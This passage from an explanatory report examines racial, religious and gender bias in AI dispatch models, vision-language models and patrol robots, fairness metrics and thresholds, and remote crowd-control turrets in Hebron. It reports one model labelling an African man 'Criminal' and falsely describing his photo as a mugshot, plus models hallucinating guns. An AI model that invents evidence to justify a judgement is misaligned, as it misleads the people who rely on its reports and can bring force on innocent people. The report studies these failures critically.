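| Religious appearance | 0.193 | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Gender | 0.117 | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Race | 0.082 | 0.109 | 0.055 |

An operator who tested only in English would have seen about half the gender effect that appeared in Mandarin. The models also differed widely. DeepSeek V3.2 had a mean shift of 0.269, eight times that of Llama 4 Maverick.

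Some shifts went against the familiar stereotype. In English, signs that a man was Muslim raised the priority by 0.385 levels on average when a caller reported that he had abandoned a bag in a subway station, but lowered it by 0.233 for the man near the monument. A few models caused most of that drop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the call's priority by 1.67 levels in English and two levels in Mandarin. When a caller reported that a man had followed them home at night, describing him as Black lowered the priority by 0.220 levels in English.

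Guey and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for racial bias, but their data can't confirm it. The models may also have treated a mention of religion or race as a sign that the caller was prejudiced. Whatever the cause, a lower priority spares the suspect an encounter with police but leaves a frightened caller waiting longer because of how the suspect looked.

The race calls compare "a Black man" with a man whose race nobody mentions, so a shift might partly reflect having any description at all. A robot tester should avoid this by adding a third version with "a white man", which would separate the effect of the man's race from the effect of describing him. Counting shifts regardless of direction also makes random variation in a model's answers look like bias, which is a reason to give more weight to the calls where most models' answers shifted in the same direction.

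### Why the unclear cases matter most

People seldom dispute the use of force against someone who is stabbing a stranger. Disputes usually arise when the evidence is ambiguous, as with a hand in a pocket, a phone in the dark or, at Kenwood, a crisp packet. In these cases, even a slight bias about race or religion can change the decision.

Human dispatchers also find these judgments hard. A 2021 study by Simpson and Orosco, which the audit cites, covered 515,155 calls to police. Dispatchers accurately classified 93% of in-progress incidents and 83% of the rest. A robot's owner, however, may use one model to answer every call, so its bias repeats across the whole site instead of varying from one dispatcher to the next.

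The mix of test cases can therefore hide the problem. Given the audit's averages, a test with 90% violent incidents and 10% unclear ones would show a mean shift of about 0.03 levels, while a test with those proportions reversed would show about 0.19. The same models would look more than five times as biased in the second test. An assessor should ask for separate results on unclear scenes and choose those scenes from the site's own logs, since the situations that are hard to judge in a car park differ from those at a hospital entrance.

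### Weapons that were not there

Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, used an image generator to make sets of four nearly identical pictures, showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. Ten of the sets showed something that might or might not be a crime, such as a person opening a window. The researchers asked four models that read images to choose between a criminal and an innocent explanation, and found no significant difference between the answers for Black and white people.

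The models' free descriptions were less reassuring. One model, mPLUG-Owl, reported a nonexistent gun in pictures of Black people holding a baseball bat or wearing a ski mask. Not all the errors were against Black people, since another model described only the white man in the ski mask as a criminal. Ten scenes are too few to measure how often models make such errors. But a patrol robot that passes a multiple-choice test could still falsely report an armed man to police, who would arrive expecting a gun.

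A written explanation doesn't necessarily make the judgement safer. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a model that labelled an African man "Criminal" and justified the label by wrongly describing his picture as a mugshot. A guard who read only the explanation would think there was evidence for the label.

Newer models have improved unevenly. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) showed eight vision-language models 1,505 real photographs of adult faces. They asked whether the person posed a security threat, whether anything could pass for a weapon, and whether anything might justify police force. Most of these questions can't be answered from a cropped face, so the right response was nearly always "cannot tell". On the legal questions, which include these, GPT-5.2 gave the right response 86% of the time and Llama 3.2 Vision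 7%. The average was 60%.

Differences between groups were much smaller. The rate of harmful answers to the legal questions differed between races by about two percentage points on average across the models. Llama 3.2 Vision had the smallest gap on one measure because it attached an unsupported label to almost everyone.

A small gap between groups can also be a large ratio, but a ratio based on very few harmful answers can be unreliable. One model gave harmful answers to 0.9% of healthcare questions about Black people and 0.1% of those about Asian people, a ratio of nine. It was asked six such questions about each of 171 Asian people, so 0.1% is about one harmful answer. One more would have roughly halved the ratio.

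The photographs in *FairLens* show different people, so a smile or a scowl could explain some of the differences. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) comes closer to a matched pair by taking one real photograph and changing only the face. The model must answer A or B when asked which version it would feel more comfortable approaching for directions. The prompt also tells the model to approximate how people judge by appearance. A biased answer could therefore mean that the model can reproduce a stereotype, not that it would act on one. An assessor should drop that instruction and add "cannot tell" as an option.

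Testing with pictures of one person at a time may miss the effect of who else is present. In *VIGNETTE*, Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed three models synthetic images of two people side by side and asked which one was having difficulty with an activity. The answers depended on the pairing. For instance, the models tended to see Indian and Vietnamese people as struggling more when the other person was Western. The question was not about threat, but a patrol robot might likewise judge the boy in the car park differently when he stands beside an elderly woman, so testers should film some scenes with other people present.

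### From a model's answer to a robot's action

None of these experiments shows what a complete robot would do to a person. A text label such as "Muslim" is explicit, whereas a camera might record a headscarf thirty metres away under a yellow lamp. The model could react less to the image than to the label because the headscarf is hard to see, or more because clothing, posture and skin tone all bias its answer in the same direction. Still photographs also leave out movement, which is often the best evidence of what somebody is doing.

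Labels can nonetheless reach a real robot's prompt. Azeem and colleagues note that the person may mention a characteristic in conversation, somebody else may mention it, or vision software may guess it from an image. An assessor can check for labels by saving the exact text that the robot's camera software sends to its language model during a patrol. If that text includes "Black male, hooded", the results with text labels are directly relevant, even if the guess about race was wrong.

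A difference in ratings also doesn't always lead to a difference in action. If the robot blocks people only at "high risk", raising someone's rating from low to medium has no effect on them, but raising it from medium to high gets them blocked. A model can also express neutral views and still make biased choices. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model played characters of different races, genders and political views and chose between two everyday actions. The researchers collected 506 scenarios in which the groups' choices differed. In one, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger.

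That study is only indirect evidence about robots, because the model was playing the characters, not judging them. The researchers also kept rewriting scenarios until differences appeared, so the figure of 506 is weak evidence of how common such bias is. The study does support testing the final command as well as the rating. For a patrol robot, the assessor would record the command sent to the motors, siren or alert system in every staged scene. This can be done safely in a closed yard, with the wheels off the ground if necessary.

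### Hiding who the person is

The obvious remedy is to keep race, religion and similar facts away from the software that judges risk. Telling a model to ignore them isn't enough. The dispatch audit's prompt told every model to classify calls only by the nature and circumstances of the incident, but the shifts still appeared.

Deleting the words works better, but other details can reveal the same information. In the audit, the signs of religion were clothes such as a turban or hijab, or a Muslim name, so removing the word "Muslim" would have left those signs in place. Blurring a face in a video leaves skin visible on the hands, and replacing the whole person with a moving stick figure can still reveal a limp or a wheelchair.

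Clothing alone can produce unequal treatment. Suppose 60% of the teenagers in one group wear hoods at night, compared with 30% in another, and the robot raises false alarms on 10% of those in hoods and 2% of the rest. Its false-alarm rates are 6.8% for the first group and 4.4% for the second, although it has no information about anyone's race. A matched-pair test with both actors in hoods would show no difference. The assessor therefore also needs to test the same actor with and without a hood, and to find out how common hoods are in each group at that site.

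Hiding characteristics can also remove information that protects people, such as signs that someone is a child or deaf and needs more time and space. The better design sends size and apparent disability to the part of the software that controls speed and waiting time, but not to the part that estimates threat. The assessor still needs to know the actors' characteristics to compare groups.

### Doing nothing when the evidence is unclear

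The other main remedy is to use no force when the evidence is ambiguous. The dispatch models' bias was concentrated in ambiguous cases, so this rule should remove most of the opportunities for bias to cause injury. It also works against prejudices that nobody has thought to test for.

Hundt and colleagues compared their simulated robot arm with one that had its emergency stop pressed. The stopped arm refused every command to sort people by invisible traits, while the working arm refused only a third of the time, so the stopped arm did better by that measure. Stopping is plainly the right response to "pack the criminal block", but a stopped patrol robot would also fail to respond to an assault.

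The remedy is therefore more convincing if it limits force without limiting help. A robot that can't tell whether a man is threatening a woman or arguing with her can turn on a light, stay back and call a guard, reporting what it saw and what is unclear. Some of those men will attack before the guard arrives. That risk is easier to accept for a robot that could only have blocked the man's way than for a school drone facing a possible gunman. A delay by the drone could lead to deaths, although a wrong guess could send it into a student.

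The robot also has to be equally unsure about everyone. On three *FairLens* questions about roles such as suspect and police officer, the models gave an unsupported answer about 28% of the time, and the gap between the groups most and least often labelled averaged 6.7 points. If a robot holds back only when its model is unsure, it won't protect people about whom the model is wrongly confident. The sample rule for the shopping-centre robot is safer because it depends on visible conduct.

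Even that rule fails if the software mistakes a harmless object for a weapon. The robot should therefore have to detect the weapon in several frames, from more than one angle where possible, before it asks the guard to approve a block. The assessor can test this by giving the same pairs of actors phones, wallets and umbrellas and counting how often the software identifies each object as a gun.

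## Choosing an alarm threshold and counting who is wrongly harmed

Raising a robot's alarm threshold makes it mistake fewer phones for guns but miss more real guns. Whoever sets the threshold also affects how those errors fall on different groups.

British police faced this choice with software that compares a suspect's picture with more than 19 million custody photographs. According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. They ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month.

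The fall from 56% to 14% overstates the loss of useful leads, because some of the lost leads were probably wrong matches. The chiefs needed to know how many correct matches they would lose for each wrong one they avoided, and who would be harmed by the wrong ones. Later tests of the same database search, described by Quinn in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, found false-match rates of 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people.

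British law sets no threshold for live face recognition cameras either. Official guidance is that forces should keep false alerts to an "acceptable level", according to Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become 'commonplace' as police use soars*. London's police set the threshold at 0.6 or higher, typically 0.64. Independent testers found the system balanced by ethnicity and gender at those settings, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. That finding would not apply to a force that chose a lower threshold.

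### Five ways to compare two groups

"Balanced" can mean several things. In the formulas below, Y is 1 for a real threat and 0 for a harmless person, and G is the person's group, a or b. The software raises an alarm when the score S is above the threshold t. P(X | Z) means the probability of X given Z.

- Equal false-alarm rates: harmless people in both groups are equally likely to set off an alarm. P(S > t | Y = 0, G = a) = P(S > t | Y = 0, G = b).
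- Equal miss rates: real threats in both groups are equally likely to escape notice. P(S ≤ t | Y = 1, G = a) = P(S ≤ t | Y = 1, G = b).
- Equalized odds: the false-alarm rates are equal and so are the miss rates.
- Equal precision: an alarm is equally likely to be correct for both groups. P(Y = 1 | S > t, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S > t, G = b).
- Calibration: any given score means the same level of danger in both groups. P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b) for every score s.

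Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced the term equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). They reject the simpler standard of flagging the same share of each group. A robot could meet that standard while stopping armed people in one group and harmless people in the other. They also define a weaker standard than equalized odds, called equal opportunity, which compares groups only on how often people who deserve the good outcome get it, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. For a patrol robot the good outcome is being left alone, so equal opportunity means equal false-alarm rates across groups.

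Precision and calibration matter more to the guard who receives the alarm. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a stricter form of calibration, in which 20% of the people who score 0.2 in each group must be threats. If 30% of the people with that score were threats in one group and 10% in the other, they argue, a decision-maker would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently by group.

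### Why the measures conflict

These measures conflicted in a dispute over COMPAS, software that rates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings were accurate, and that Northpointe's finding made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable.

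Her argument needs only four quantities. The base rate, p, is the share of people who are real threats. FPR is the false-alarm rate, FNR is the miss rate, and PPV is the precision. Among N people, pN are threats and (1 − p)N are harmless. The software therefore raises pN × (1 − FNR) correct alarms and (1 − p)N × FPR false ones. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, so the number of false alarms per correct alarm is

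(1 − PPV)/PPV = [(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × (1 − FNR)]

Rearranging this gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate, the last two terms are the same for both, so their false-alarm rates must differ whenever their base rates do. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so p/(1 − p) was 1.04 and 0.64. Even well-designed software with equal precision and miss rates for both groups would have a false-alarm rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

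Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. A calibrated score can have equal averages across groups, both for harmless people and for real threats, only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) lists later results, including a proof that equal error rates conflict even with a weaker form of calibration.

The problem remains for a robot even when base rates are very small. In the earlier example, 2 in 10,000 people in one group and 1 in 10,000 in another carried weapons. About 17% of alarms were correct in the first group and 9% in the second, although the detector worked equally well on both. The operator could equalise precision by doubling the false-alarm rate for the first group, but that would stop twice as many of its harmless members without making anyone safer.

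For a robot that uses force, equal false-alarm rates are a better target than equal precision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about detention, where a false alarm means holding someone who would not have offended. It suggests that equal miss rates may matter more for a screening test that only triggers a second look. Blocking a person's way is closer to detention, while sending a guard a picture is closer to screening.

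Miss-rate formulas sort misses by the dangerous person's group. But a robot's failure to notice an attacker harms the victim, not the attacker, and the victim may belong to a different group. An assessor should therefore also sort missed attacks by the victim's group.

### From false alarms to injuries

Suppose a patrol robot has 100,000 encounters a year with each of two groups, and 10 encounters in each group involve a real threat. Suppose also that every alarm leads to force, and 2% of uses of force cause a serious injury. These figures are invented to illustrate what happens when threats are rare.

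| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Real threats | 10 | 10 |
| Threats caught (90%) | 9 | 9 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| False alarms | about 100 | about 300 |
| Share of flagged people who are harmless | 92% | 97% |
| Harmless people seriously hurt | 2 | 6 |

The software correctly clears 99.9% of the harmless people in group A, but 92% of the people it flags there are harmless, because harmless people far outnumber threats. The base rates are equal in this example, so Chouldechova's identity doesn't justify the extra false alarms in group B. To use it as a justification, a vendor would have to show that threats were about three times as common in that group.

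A low false-alarm rate doesn't prove that a system is useful. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that London's rail police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, which led to one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

The number of harmless people hurt comes from a simple sum:

wrongful injuries = harmless encounters × false-alarm rate × chance of injury

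The chance of injury is the chance that a false alarm ends with someone seriously hurt. If a guard has to approve force, it includes the chance that the guard wrongly approves it.

The number of encounters depends on a group's exposure, or how often its members come within the robot's reach. If members of group B cross the car park twice as often as members of group A, their false alarms rise to 600 and their injuries to 12. Frailty raises the chance of injury, since a push that makes a twenty-year-old stumble may break an eighty-year-old's hip. If members of group B are also twice as likely to be injured by the same force, their injuries rise to 24. Group B then has twelve times as many wrongful injuries as group A, although its false-alarm rate is only three times as high.

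Equal error rates don't give equal harm. If an engineer reduced group B's false-alarm rate to 0.1%, the group would still suffer 8 wrongful injuries, compared with 2 in group A, because its members are more exposed and more frail. To cut that number to 2 through software alone, the engineer would have to reduce the rate to 0.025%.

Exposure also varies within a group. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, someone who passes the robot twice a day can expect about two false alarms a year, and someone who passes once a week about one every six years. False alarms probably also cluster on particular people. A man whose walking stick looks like a rifle may set off the robot every night, and the average rate for his group would not show this.

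Hardt and colleagues propose equalising error rates without retraining the software, by giving each group its own threshold. The operator could raise group B's threshold until its false-alarm rate fell to 0.1%. But the robot would have to guess every stranger's race before choosing a threshold, and wrong guesses would create new errors. It would also use group membership in a decision about force, which the sample rule forbids. Equalising both error rates can also require randomness, so that two people with the same score and group could get different results. That may be tolerable for a credit score, but it would be very hard to justify in a decision to use force on someone.

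### Where owners send the machines

An owner largely controls who is exposed to a robot by choosing its route. Isaacs and colleagues expect police to deploy robots in poorer areas and communities of colour, as they have other technology, unless policies prevent it. Nobody seems to have counted patrol robots by neighbourhood, so the best evidence comes from other equipment.

According to the London Assembly's *Over half of all facial recognition deployments last year* (2025), a statement critical of the practice, more than half of the 180 deployments in London in 2024 were in areas with a higher proportion of Black residents than the city average. The local news site South West Londoner puts the figure for 2025 at almost half. These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how many areas are above the average. Black Londoners live mostly in certain parts of the city, so probably fewer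 than half of its areas are above the average. If so, the figures suggest some concentration of deployments in those areas. The difference is clearer at individual sites such as Thornton Heath, which is 40.1% Black, and Northumberland Park, which is 36%, compared with about 13.5% for London as a whole in the 2021 census.

Crime records don't guarantee a proportionate response, though police can cite them to justify where they send cameras. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) modelled the placement of officers in Baltimore. The researchers called a neighbourhood over-policed if its share of police was larger than its share of crime. When algorithms placed officers using records of aggravated assault, nine of the ten neighbourhoods they most often over-policed were Black, and the other was Downtown. The officers were simulated, and a robot's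 owner may choose routes for different reasons. Even so, an owner who cites crime figures should have to show that patrols are in proportion to them.

A robot's owner can change its route more easily than its detector. Halving the time that a robot spends outside a night shelter roughly halves the wrongful injuries there, even if the software stays the same. The owner should also check whether the new route leaves anyone without protection, because people near the robot receive its help as well as its false alarms.

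### How many encounters a test needs

Fairness is difficult to judge from a handful of errors. London's live facial recognition cameras, for example, scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and falsely flagged ten people, eight of them Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Officers did not stop four of the ten and spoke to the others for less than five minutes. The police said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

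That depends on who walked past. If half of the people scanned were Black, at least eight of ten false alerts would fall on Black people by chance about 5% of the time. If 40% were, the chance would be about 1%, and if the crowd matched London as a whole, it would be less than 1 in 200,000. Ten cases are enough to raise serious doubt unless close to half of those scanned were Black. But the cause may be the watchlist rather than the software. Jake Hurtfurt of the campaign group Big Brother Watch told South West Londoner that the watchlist disproportionately targets ethnic minorities. Such a list can produce more false matches for people who resemble the faces on it, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

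An assessor can work out in advance how many encounters a comparison needs. A standard approximation for the number in each group is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' false-alarm rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of finding a real difference (its power). To distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.3%, the assessor needs roughly 7,800 harmless encounters with each group, which should produce about 8 false alarms in one and 23 in the other.

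Vendors may offer a run of trials without a single false alarm as proof of safety. If the true false-alarm rate is r, the chance of 1,000 clean trials is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.3%. A thousand clean trials therefore rule out only rates above about 0.3%, the rate at which six people in group B were hurt. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials. Each group has to be tested separately, so if only 100 of the vendor's thousand trials involved older people, the false-alarm rate for older people could still be as high as 3%. The trials also have to be independent, so a thousand frames of one man standing by his car count as little more than one trial.

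Filming 7,800 staged scenes for each group would be impractical. The matched-pair test can work with 200 because it uses situations that are hard to judge, where false alarms are common. It can show whether race changes the robot's judgement, but not how often false alarms happen on an ordinary night. The operator can measure that rate by running the robot on its normal route with its alarms recorded and its physical responses switched off. With the traffic in the example, the robot would take about a month to record 7,800 encounters with each group. People would still have to review the footage to decide who was harmless and, as far as possible, which group each person belonged to.

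Unfairness would take much longer to detect from injuries than from false alarms. In the example, group B has six injuries and group A has two, but if the true risks were the same, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 29% of the time. The false alarms that led to those injuries split 300 to 100, which would almost never happen by chance if the risks were equal. An assessor who counts only serious injuries could watch a plainly unfair robot for years without being able to prove that it is unfair.

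### What a fair threshold should equalise

People disagree about what an owner should do with these numbers. Suppose the owner in the example can choose one of four thresholds or remove the robot. Half of the real threats that the robot doesn't catch leave a victim seriously injured, and the victims come equally from both groups. The last three columns count everyone seriously hurt, whether by an attacker or through a false alarm.

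| Choice | Threats caught, of 20 | False-alarm rates, A and B | Hurt in A | Hurt in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 0 | none | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Low threshold | 19 | 0.3% and 0.9% | 6.25 | 18.25 | 24.5 |
| Current threshold | 18 | 0.1% and 0.3% | 2.5 | 6.5 | 9 |
| High threshold | 14 | 0.02% and 0.08% | 1.9 | 3.1 | 5 |
| Very high threshold | 8 | 0.005% and 0.02% | 3.1 | 3.4 | 6.5 |

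At the current threshold, the robot reduces the number of people hurt from 10 to 9, but it makes group A safer and group B less safe than they would be with no robot. An owner who reported only the total would present this as an improvement.

The argument for equalising error rates is that harmless people who behave alike should run the same risk of being stopped. Kleinberg and colleagues write that harmless people in the group with higher scores "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". That reasoning fits a rule for force based on conduct. But equalising error rates ignores exposure and frailty, and the result can depend on how an assessor measures the gap. When the owner moves from the current threshold to the high one, the difference between the groups' false-alarm rates shrinks from 0.2 percentage points to 0.06, but their ratio grows from three to four. Researchers more commonly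 use the difference, while *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) uses the ratio. By the ratio, the high threshold is less fair, although it injures far fewer people in both groups.

Equalising injuries accounts for differences in exposure and frailty, but totals can mislead when the groups differ in size. If a town has 95,000 people in one group and 5,000 in another, equal totals would make each member of the smaller group nineteen times as likely to be hurt as each member of the larger one. The comparison should therefore use injuries per person. Even then, an owner could equalise these rates by steering the robot towards sturdier people, which would not be an improvement.

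Others would choose the threshold with the least total harm, which is the high one in the table. That total includes harm from both missed attacks and false alarms, so the choice depends on how much each error matters. Chouldechova cites estimates for criminal risk scores in which a miss is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. In the table, a miss causes 25 times as many serious injuries as a false alarm, yet the high threshold still does less harm than the current one because false alarms are so much more common. But the total doesn't reflect who is hurt. It also counts injuries by the robot and by an attacker equally, although an owner is usually more responsible for hurting someone than for failing to protect them. If injuries by the robot counted double, the high and very high thresholds would tie.

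Another view gives priority to whoever is worst off. Its strictest form, maximin, is associated with the philosopher John Rawls and requires the owner to choose the option that is best for the worst-off group. Group B is worst off at every threshold, and it does best at the high one, with 3.1 people hurt. The high threshold also causes the least overall harm in this example, but the two goals can conflict. If a new detector saved twenty people in group A and hurt one more in group B, an owner following maximin would reject it. The result also depends on how finely an assessor divides people, because older women in wheelchairs may be worse off than any larger group but have too few encounters for the assessor to detect it.

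### The levelling-down objection

An owner who wanted only equality would remove the robot. Five people in each group would then be hurt, compared with 1.9 and 3.1 under the high threshold. Both groups would be worse off, and the only gain would be equality. Philosophers call this levelling down and use it as an objection to the idea that only equality matters.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that common fairness methods routinely narrow gaps between groups by making results worse for some or all of them. They cite work on computer vision in which most methods narrowed the gap by finding fewer of the real cases in every group, on average. Developers can overlook this damage because they often report fairness only as the gap, which doesn't show whether one group gained or the other lost. An assessor should insist on seeing each group's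 rates before and after any fairness fix.

Most egalitarians are pluralists who also value people's welfare, so they can reply that removing the robot would be better in one respect but worse overall. Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen argue that a proper principle of equality already prefers outcomes in which everyone is better off. They illustrate the objection with a lifeboat that will sink unless one of its three passengers goes overboard. Strict equality would let all three drown, so they reject that version of the principle.

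There is also a political argument for levelling down: if the robot stopped wealthy shoppers as often as it stops people sleeping rough, the owner might fix it quickly. That may well be true, but levelling down would injure harmless people to put pressure on the owner, and publishing the figures for each group might have the same effect. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that levelling down can itself cause stigma and weaken solidarity between groups.

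The objection doesn't always count against removing a robot. At the low threshold, both groups would be safer without the robot, and at the current threshold group B would be. Removing it in either case would benefit real people, so it would not be levelling down in the sense philosophers object to. An owner who invokes the objection has to show that each group is better off with the robot than without it.

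Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest replacing equal rates with minimum standards that a system must meet for every group. A patrol robot's owner could set limits on the false-alarm rate and on wrongful injuries per person, and keep the robot from using force until it met both limits for every group. This approach rules out levelling down because making the robot worse for group A never helps it pass for group B. It still allows inequality below the limits, so a threefold gap there should prompt a matched-pair test.

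Maximum false-alarm rates are hardest to check for small groups. Even a busy site might take years to record the 3,000 harmless encounters with wheelchair users needed to rule out a rate above 0.1%. Until then, the owner can limit the chance of injury instead, for example by keeping the robot two metres away from anyone in a wheelchair and never letting it block their path.

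## Judging force used on crowds

A patrol robot can keep two metres away from someone in a wheelchair in a nearly empty car park, but it may not have room to do so in a crowd of several hundred people. Gas or a stray projectile can also hurt people in the crowd whom the operator never noticed. The purpose of the force may also differ, since police and soldiers sometimes want to stop one person who is throwing stones and sometimes want everybody to leave.

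### What a crowd does to the evidence

Tracking software follows each person in a crowd from frame to frame by matching position and appearance. When two people in dark jackets cross in the camera's view, the software may start following the wrong one, an error called an identity switch. An operator who marked a stone-thrower before the crossing could then be aiming at a bystander. These switches are probably more common among people who dress alike, such as pupils in uniform, so those groups could be wrongly hit more often.

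Someone in a crowd can throw a stone in a second and then stand among people who have thrown nothing. A person pulling an attacker off a victim may look like a second attacker. If 10 people in a crowd of 500 are throwing stones, presence alone gives a person only a 2% chance of being one of them, which doesn't justify hurting that person. Unlike race, presence in a crowd is often a choice, but peaceful protest is a right, and some people may be there only because they live on that street.

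### Selecting a person and dispersing a group

Force against a selected person must be justified by that person's conduct, while a dispersal order is based on the state of the whole gathering and moves peaceful and violent people alike. Both must be necessary and proportionate, but anyone judging a dispersal has to count the harm to everyone it could affect.

An order to use force on a crowd can be indiscriminate even when the weapon is precise. Suppose a turret lands 20 gas canisters within a metre of the chosen spots, and each cloud reaches 30 people, one of whom has thrown a stone. Of the 600 exposures, 580 affect peaceful people. An audit of the software would record no false alarms, because the software never classified anyone as a threat. The assessor should instead count how many peaceful people were hurt for each violent person stopped.

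An order to leave can also be harder for some people to obey. If gas will spread 50 metres and police give a minute's warning, someone walking at 1.2 metres a second gets 72 metres away. Someone with a walking frame, moving at 0.4 metres a second, gets 24 metres away and is still in the gas. That person would need just over two minutes to get clear.

### The turrets in Hebron and Al-Aroub

In September 2022, the Israeli army installed a remotely operated turret over a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. It can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. The army also put two turrets on a guard tower above Al-Aroub, a crowded Palestinian refugee camp. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022) includes accounts from the army, residents and Michal Mor, the chief executive of Smart Shooter, which built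 the turrets.

A soldier inside a guard tower chooses the target and the ammunition. The software tracks the target, calculates the aim from factors such as distance and wind speed, and can lock onto a particular part of the body. When the soldier presses the trigger, the software fires only once the aim is right.

This division of work may explain why descriptions of the turrets conflict. Kamal Abu Hishesh, a camp resident quoted by Min (2022) in *Israel deploys AI-powered robot guns that can track targets*, said that a soldier presses a button and the gun then "fires by itself". Mor said that a human always decides on the target. Both could be right, since the software times the shot after the soldier chooses the person. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Israel Deploys AI-Controlled Machine Gun at Hebron Checkpoint* omits the soldier and describes a system that "autonomously tracks and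 fires at targets". An assessor who relied on that summary would look for bias in how the software chooses targets, when the soldier makes that choice.

The army said it was testing the system. It said remote control reduced the risk to soldiers and improved supervision, and that soldiers could aim at "less sensitive" parts of the body and avoid bystanders. Residents of Al-Aroub told the Los Angeles Times that the turrets fired without warning and had repeatedly drenched the camp in gas. Abu Hishesh described clashes almost every night, with gas landing up and down the hill. A shopkeeper, Hussein al Muzyeen, said people had learned to keep their doors and windows shut.

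Mor told Min that "none of the bystanders can be hit by the weapon". That can't be true of tear gas, however well a soldier aims it. The claim is more plausible for a sponge-tipped bullet, but still too strong. A round travelling at 80 metres a second takes half a second to cover 40 metres, and a person running at four metres a second moves two metres in that time. The software can allow for the target's movement, but it can't predict that somebody else will run into the line of fire.

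The type of ammunition matters more to bystanders than the quality of the tracking, and an army can change the ammunition by issuing an order. AURDIP's *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*, which reproduces a report from the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, quotes the army as ruling out remote live fire and saying the Hebron turret would fire only sponge-tipped bullets during the pilot. By November, the army described the system it was testing as including tear gas. Smart Shooter also advertises turrets that can carry an assault rifle, according to Vice's *Israel Deploys AI-Powered Turret in the West Bank*.

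Comparing error rates between groups would reveal little at Al-Aroub, because the people below the tower are overwhelmingly Palestinian. Any unfairness would lie mainly in the army's decisions about where to put the turrets and when to fire them. Issa Amro, an activist in Hebron, objects that Palestinians have become test subjects for Israeli companies. An assessor should ask whether the army would use the same device, under the same orders, on Israeli settlers who threw stones. Haaretz reported that police had used tear-gas drones on demonstrators inside Israel in 2021, so remote crowd control also occurs outside the occupied territories. But the known turrets of this kind all overlook places where Palestinians live or pass through.

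The army has since extended the system. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported turrets in Bethlehem as well as Hebron, and Who Profits, a research group that campaigns against companies involved in the occupation, reports one above Bethlehem's Aida refugee camp. Global Voices' *Israel is using surveillance technology to subjugate and target Palestinians* (2024) includes a photograph from that year showing the Hebron turret still in place. The army doesn't appear to have published how many rounds the turrets have fired or whom they have hit, so outsiders can't check its account or the residents'.

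### An early attempt to pick out violent people

At Al-Aroub, soldiers must judge for themselves who is violent. Singh, Patil and Omkar (2018), in *Eye in the Sky*, tried to automate that judgement with a small camera drone. Their software found each person, marked 14 points on the body, such as elbows and knees, and used the angles between the limbs to label the person as punching, kicking, stabbing, shooting, strangling or doing none of these.

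The software was right 94.1% of the time when one person in the picture was violent. Its accuracy fell with each additional violent person, to 84.0% with five, so the error rate nearly tripled. Singh and colleagues suggested that the software was missing some people or misreading their poses. No picture contained more than ten people, so the software was not tested on large crowds.

The test was also easier than a real protest. Twenty-five volunteers aged 18 to 25 acted out the violence, and the drone hovered no more than eight metres up. The researchers divided the images of people at random between training and testing, so the same volunteers probably appeared in both, and the software may have partly learned how those individuals moved. Nearly half of the people shown were violent. In a crowd of 1,000 with ten violent people, the software would flag about nine of them and 111 peaceful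 people if it kept its overall accuracy of 88.8% for both violent and peaceful people.

Limb angles have one advantage for fairness, because they don't include skin colour or clothing. But the test included no children or older people, and someone on crutches has unusual limb angles. The system is now eight years old, so its results don't show how well current software performs. A vendor could still get impressive figures today by testing software on actors who also appear in its training data and having half of them throw punches.

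### Who is hurt by projectiles

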